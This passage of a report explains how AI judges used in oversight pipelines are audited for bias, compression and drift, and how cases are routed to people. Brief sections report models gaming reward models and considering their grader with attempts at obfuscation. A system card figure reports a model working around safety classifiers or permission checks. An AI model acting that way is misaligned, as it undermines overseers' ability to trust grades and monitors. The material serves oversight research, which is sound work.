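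One anchor is enough to fix the zero point of a scale, but detecting compression takes anchors at different levels of quality. In the running example, groups of anchors at qualities of 40 and 80 would reveal the judge's slope of 0.5. Likewise, detecting a shared preference for length takes both long and short anchors of known quality.

Testing organisations already use anchors routinely. Patz and colleagues describe check-sets, papers that experts have scored in advance, and anchor papers from earlier years, which show whether standards have changed. A team that relies on AI judges can do the same by having them rescore a fixed set of outputs whenever a provider updates the model. Errors that graders made in scoring the anchors will carry over into the scale.

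## Using corrected graders in an oversight pipeline

In an oversight pipeline, an AI judge grades every output and people check some of them. A correction from an audit has to keep working as the judge and the outputs change. The judge in the running example needs two corrections, a constant of 5 points for its scores and a factor of 2.36 for its stated SD. Suppose the team using it tracks only the correlation between its scores and human scores, which is 0.63.

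1. **Fit.** The team estimates both numbers from 100 audited outputs. The correlation is 0.63 with or without the constant, so it gives no hint that the judge needs one.
2. **Test.** The team tries the correction on new outputs that people have scored. If a programming mistake subtracts 5 points instead of adding them, the judge becomes 10 points too harsh and the correlation stays at 0.63.
3. **Apply.** The corrected scores go to a pass mark or a review queue. If the software still uses the judge's stated SD of 3, many wrong verdicts look safe. Correlation takes no account of stated uncertainty.
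4. **Monitor.** The judge regularly rescores a fixed set of outputs. If a new version scores everything 10 points lower, the correlation doesn't move.
5. **Refit.** The team estimates both numbers again when the judge, the rubric or the type of work changes. If it keeps the old ones, a harsher judge looks like a decline in quality.

Quadratically weighted kappa would reveal the mistake in step 2, because it would be 0.36 instead of 0.57. But it wouldn't show whether the scores were too high or too low, and it doesn't account for stated uncertainty.

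### When the model behind the judge changes

Sunkavalli measured how five model changes affected the scores of the 977 Portuguese essays. All five shifted the average score by more than chance could explain.

| Change | Shift in average score | Correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
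| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

The shifts had no common direction, even within the Sonnet family. The correlations changed by at most 0.03, and Sonnet's rose slightly when its average fell by 133 points.

Sunkavalli had predicted that kappa would stay the same too, but it clearly changed in four of the five cases. The exception was Llama, whose bias went from +30 to −40. Kappa depends on the size of a bias but not on its sign, which probably explains why it did not clearly change despite a 71-point shift.

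A better monitor has the old and new versions score the same essays and tests whether the average change differs from zero. Differences in essay quality cancel out, and the test needs no human scores. The change still varied from essay to essay, with an SD of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair of versions. With 20 essays, the average change therefore has a standard error of 11 to 23 points, which was small enough for the test to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time.

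The Opus shift of 19 points was too small to detect reliably with 20 essays. Even with the lowest SD, 47, it would be only 1.8 standard errors from zero. With 100 essays it would be 4.0 standard errors from zero, and Sunkavalli's test detected it 99% of the time. In general, detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many essays, so a team should choose the number of essays based on the smallest shift that would affect its decisions.

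The test also raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, so a team that ran it weekly could expect two or three a year. Monitoring kappa requires human scores and is less sensitive, catching the 133-point shift 77% of the time with 20 essays.

Rescoring the fixed set shows how far the judge's average has moved, but the team needs human scores to tell whether the new version also compresses differences more or makes larger errors. If the set already has human scores, the team can use it to refit the correction.

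These results cover announced version changes on one hosting platform. To catch unannounced changes, Sunkavalli also had every judge score the same 12 essays at three points during the study. The only problem this revealed was that the provider had withdrawn Sonnet 4.

### Moving a correction to other work

Afrin and Shihab tested whether corrections for stated probabilities still work on a different kind of task. They used eight domains, including maths, code, summaries and reading comprehension, with 40 answers in each. Eight small judges stated the probability that each answer was correct. For each judge, the researchers fitted corrections in each domain and tested them in the other seven, which gave 448 transfers.

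The table shows average Brier scores, calculated from the changes they report. Harm means that the correction made the Brier score worse.

| Correction | Brier score | Transfers harmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | |
| Slope and intercept from another domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Slope from another domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Slope from the seven other domains combined | 0.251 | 17% |
| Slope from 16 labels in the new domain | 0.243 | 9% |

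The second row is the linear correction in log-odds. Its intercept depends partly on how often answers were right in the old domain, and that rate may be very different in the new one. The small samples made this worse because, with 24 labels per fit, a fifth of the fits had a slope close to zero and so replaced every probability with roughly the old domain's accuracy.

The slope transferred better, but mostly because these judges were so overconfident that almost any reduction in confidence helped. Answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25, and only the correction that used labels from the new domain narrowly beat that score.

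For a better judge, a correction fitted to another domain can be worse than no correction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.232 without correction, 0.284 with a slope and intercept from another domain, and 0.180 with a slope and intercept fitted to 16 labels from the new domain. It was the only frontier model in the study, so this result is suggestive at most.

A team can't detect a bad transfer from rankings, because changing the slope leaves the order of the answers the same. The difference in accuracy between two domains didn't reliably predict harm either. Its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Measuring that difference also requires labels from the new domain, and those labels are more useful for fitting a new correction.

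Corrections for scores have the same problem. When Sunkavalli's judges gave Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 SDs of the human scores, depending on the judge. A new rubric can therefore require a new constant even when the essays and the judge stay the same.

The size of a judge's errors can also change. In the UK marking study, Corsi and colleagues found that the models' combined marks were off by an average of 5.2 points at Cambridge and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan. Differences in the mix of grades explained only 0.4 points of that gap. For work that deserved a mark in the 60s, the error was more than twice as large at Manchester Metropolitan as at Cambridge. Noisier human marks at Manchester Metropolitan could partly explain this, but intervals based on the Cambridge errors would still have missed far too many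 of those marks.

### Training against the judge

Using a judge's scores as a training reward shifts the outputs toward whatever raises the scores. Suppose the example's judge adds 6 points to any answer that ends with a summary. Almost no answers do this before training, so the bonus barely affects the audit. Once training makes every answer end with a summary, the average score rises by 6 points without any improvement in quality, and adding the old constant of 5 makes the average 6 points too high. The correlation doesn't change, because every answer gets the same bonus. If only weak answers gained summaries, the judge's slope would also fall.

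Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, and smaller reward models trained on its judgments supplied the reward. As optimisation continued, the small models' scores kept rising while the large model's scores peaked and then fell. The experiment shows that a rising score can stop indicating better quality, but not how quickly this happens with today's judges and real human graders.

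Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain less direct evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model discusses in its written reasoning how it will be graded or rewarded. *Section 4a*, a summary of an Anthropic alignment assessment, mentions occasional cases in which a model considered its grader without writing this down, some of which included attempts at obfuscation. But a model can think about its grader and still do good work, so these cases alone don't show that scores no longer reflect quality.

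To find out, developers could have people score outputs from before and after training, then compare the judge's intercept and slope between the two sets. Stress tests provide a cheaper warning by changing an answer in ways that shouldn't affect its score. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 method of this kind by Akter and colleagues.

### More judges and more runs

Averaging several judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If each judge's errors have the same SD and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k judges has an error of

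SD × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k)

In the UK marking study, the three models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.78 after allowing for the human mark. Without that adjustment, the correlations were above 0.9, partly because all three models overrated weak work and underrated strong work. The table shows how little averaging helps when judges have a noise SD of 5 and their errors correlate at 0.76.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.76 |
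|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.4 |

Noise in the human marks makes the models' errors look more alike than they are. If a marker was too harsh on an essay, three accurate models would all seem too generous. But this probably doesn't explain most of the correlation. An earlier study of compulsory UK psychology units found correlations between markers as low as 0.47. If the marks had a reliability of 0.47, the models' errors would still have a correlation of roughly 0.65. Markers agreed less in optional units, where noise could explain more of the correlation.

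The average of the three models was no more accurate than the best single model at any of the universities. It was still useful, because the best model differed between universities and the average was nearly as accurate as the best one at each. But agreement among the models was a poor sign of accuracy, since they agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

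Running one judge repeatedly helps even less, because it averages out only the noise between runs. In Sunkavalli's variance table, that noise accounts for about a fifth of the variance that doesn't come from the essays or their topics, so even unlimited runs would leave the other four fifths. The best judge, averaged over three runs, still made larger errors than a second trained rater on three of the four sets of English essays.

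### Which cases to send to people

Human review is most useful where it is likely to change a decision. With a pass mark, it is most likely to do so for outputs whose corrected scores are close to the mark relative to the judge's actual error. Suppose the team in the example has a pass mark of 70 and reviews every output with more than a 5% chance of being on the wrong side of it.

| SD used for the rule | Scores sent for review | Share of outputs |
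|---|---|---|
| Stated (3) | Within 4.9 points of 70 | 22% |
| Actual (7.07) | Within 11.6 points of 70 | 59% |

With the stated SD, an output with a corrected score of 64 fails without review because its chance of deserving a pass appears to be 2%, when it is actually 20%. Reviewing 59% of the outputs may be too expensive, but the team should at least know how many wrong decisions would remain if it reviewed fewer.

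Teams that want to know how experts as a group would label each output should send the experts the cases where the judge's estimate of their views is uncertain, since more labels don't reduce disagreement among the experts themselves. Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, which has 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Half of each pair's labels were available to the method, and the other half served as the truth. The method started with 0 to 10 known labels per pair, and each selection rule then chose a tenth of the pairs for more labelling.

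| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Greatest ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Greatest total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, with a wide interval of roughly 20% to 145%. This advantage disappeared when the rules could choose fewer pairs. The errors in the table are sums over about 311 pairs, so even the best rule removed only about 0.05 of error per pair, on a measure that runs from 0 to 2.

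Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well and needs no model. Lail's regression gave the judge about equal weight on every pair, so its estimate of ignorance depended mostly on the number of labels. Ranking by ignorance did better than counting labels in simulations where the judge's reliability varied more, but no experiment with real judges has yet shown that advantage.

Whatever rule a team uses to choose verdicts for human review, it should also send reviewers a small random sample so that they keep auditing the judge's high-confidence verdicts.

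### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A stronger AI judge can take some of the cases that would otherwise go to people. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested this with JEV, a cheap judge that returns only probabilities. When JEV's confidence was below 0.9, a threshold fixed in advance, the pair of answers went to GPT-6, which costs about 277 times as much per judgment. This sent 31% of the 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. The combination was right on 93.4% of all pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone.

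Thresholds don't transfer reliably between benchmarks either. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the researchers used 96 labelled pairs to choose a threshold of 0.7. This threshold raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on one benchmark and lowered it by 4.8 points on another, which had supplied only 32 of the pairs.

They therefore recommend collecting about 100 labels from each new type of work and accepting a threshold only if a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy stays within two points. This stricter rule reduced the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to 5%. In a live test on two new types of work, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

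Passing cases on to a stronger judge can't repair errors that both judges make. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was also wrong on 15 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong. It also can't repair the first judge's confident errors, because those are never passed on. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99, it was wrong on 12% when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one, compared with 5% when the styles matched.

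### Limiting the error rate by abstaining

A judge can also decline to give a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a way to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit.

1. Run the judge on answers whose correctness is known, and record its verdict and its uncertainty for each.
2. For each possible threshold, count the verdicts that would be accepted and the errors among them.
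3. Calculate a 95% upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold. For example, 5 errors in 100 accepted verdicts give a bound of about 10%.
4. Use the most permissive threshold whose bound is below the limit.

The judge's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because the threshold comes from its observed errors. The method does need a reasonable number of labels. For a 5% limit, at least 59 accepted verdicts have to be free of errors.

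In the full version, an uncertain judge searches the web and tries again under a second threshold, abstaining only if it is still unsure. The team tested four judges on four sets of factual questions, using 1,000 labelled answers to set the thresholds each time. The average error rate stayed at or below the limit in every combination. The table shows how many verdicts remained when Qwen3-14B judged the answers of a smaller Qwen model.

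| Limit on errors | TriviaQA: verdicts accepted | HotpotQA: verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 15% | 98% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

A strict limit can leave nearly all the work to people. With a 5% limit on HotpotQA, which has the harder questions, people would have to judge 98% of the answers.

The guarantee covers only the average error among accepted verdicts, so errors could still be frequent on one topic. Strictly, it also applies only to thresholds fixed in advance, but the method searches many pairs for the best one. Badshah and colleagues offer a more conservative version that accounts for this search. In the main tests, the correctness labels came from another language model that had seen the reference answers, so the results don't show how often people would disagree with the accepted verdicts.

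The team repeated the web searches about three months later. The search results had changed a lot, but the error rate stayed below every limit. The judge and the questions were the same, so we can't infer much from this about what a new version of the judge would do.

### How developers and evaluators report on their graders

AI graders produce some of the main safety results that developers publish. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises how Anthropic tests a model's behaviour. An investigator model probes the model in 2,300 sessions, and a separate judge scores the tested model's behaviour on about 30 dimensions.

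Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a section on potential blind spots of the audit. The card's executive summary calls Mythos 5.1 a slight regression from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but gives no figures for the judge's bias, compression or calibration. A small difference between two models is hard to interpret without knowing whether the judge is equally severe on both.

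The summary also reports that monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure includes only the cases monitoring caught. If monitoring caught half of all such cases, the true rate would be twice as high.

OpenAI compared two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and Sol, on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged roughly half as many cases of serious misaligned behaviour from Astra as from Sol. This means Astra misbehaved half as often only if the monitor is equally good at catching misbehaviour in both models. If it caught 80% of Sol's serious cases and 40% of Astra's, the two would have misbehaved equally often.

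Validation results often combine different errors in one number. RAND reports that, on four benchmarks, graders with a single good rubric had a mean absolute error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of its baseline graders. This reduction could come from less bias, a better spread, less noise or a mixture of these.

OpenAI's GDPval grader agreed with experts 66% of the time overall. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a short note on that result, adds that the grader matched experts less closely when it assessed capable OpenAI models. An overall agreement rate can therefore overstate the grader's performance on the models that matter most to the developer.

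None of these headline figures separates bias, spread and calibration, but academic audits show that it can be done. Lyu and Thompson published each judge's bias and spread, and Corsi and colleagues also examined the models' stated confidence. With enough second human ratings, even the running example's audit of 100 outputs could report the bias, the slope, the judge noise and the ratio of actual to stated error separately.
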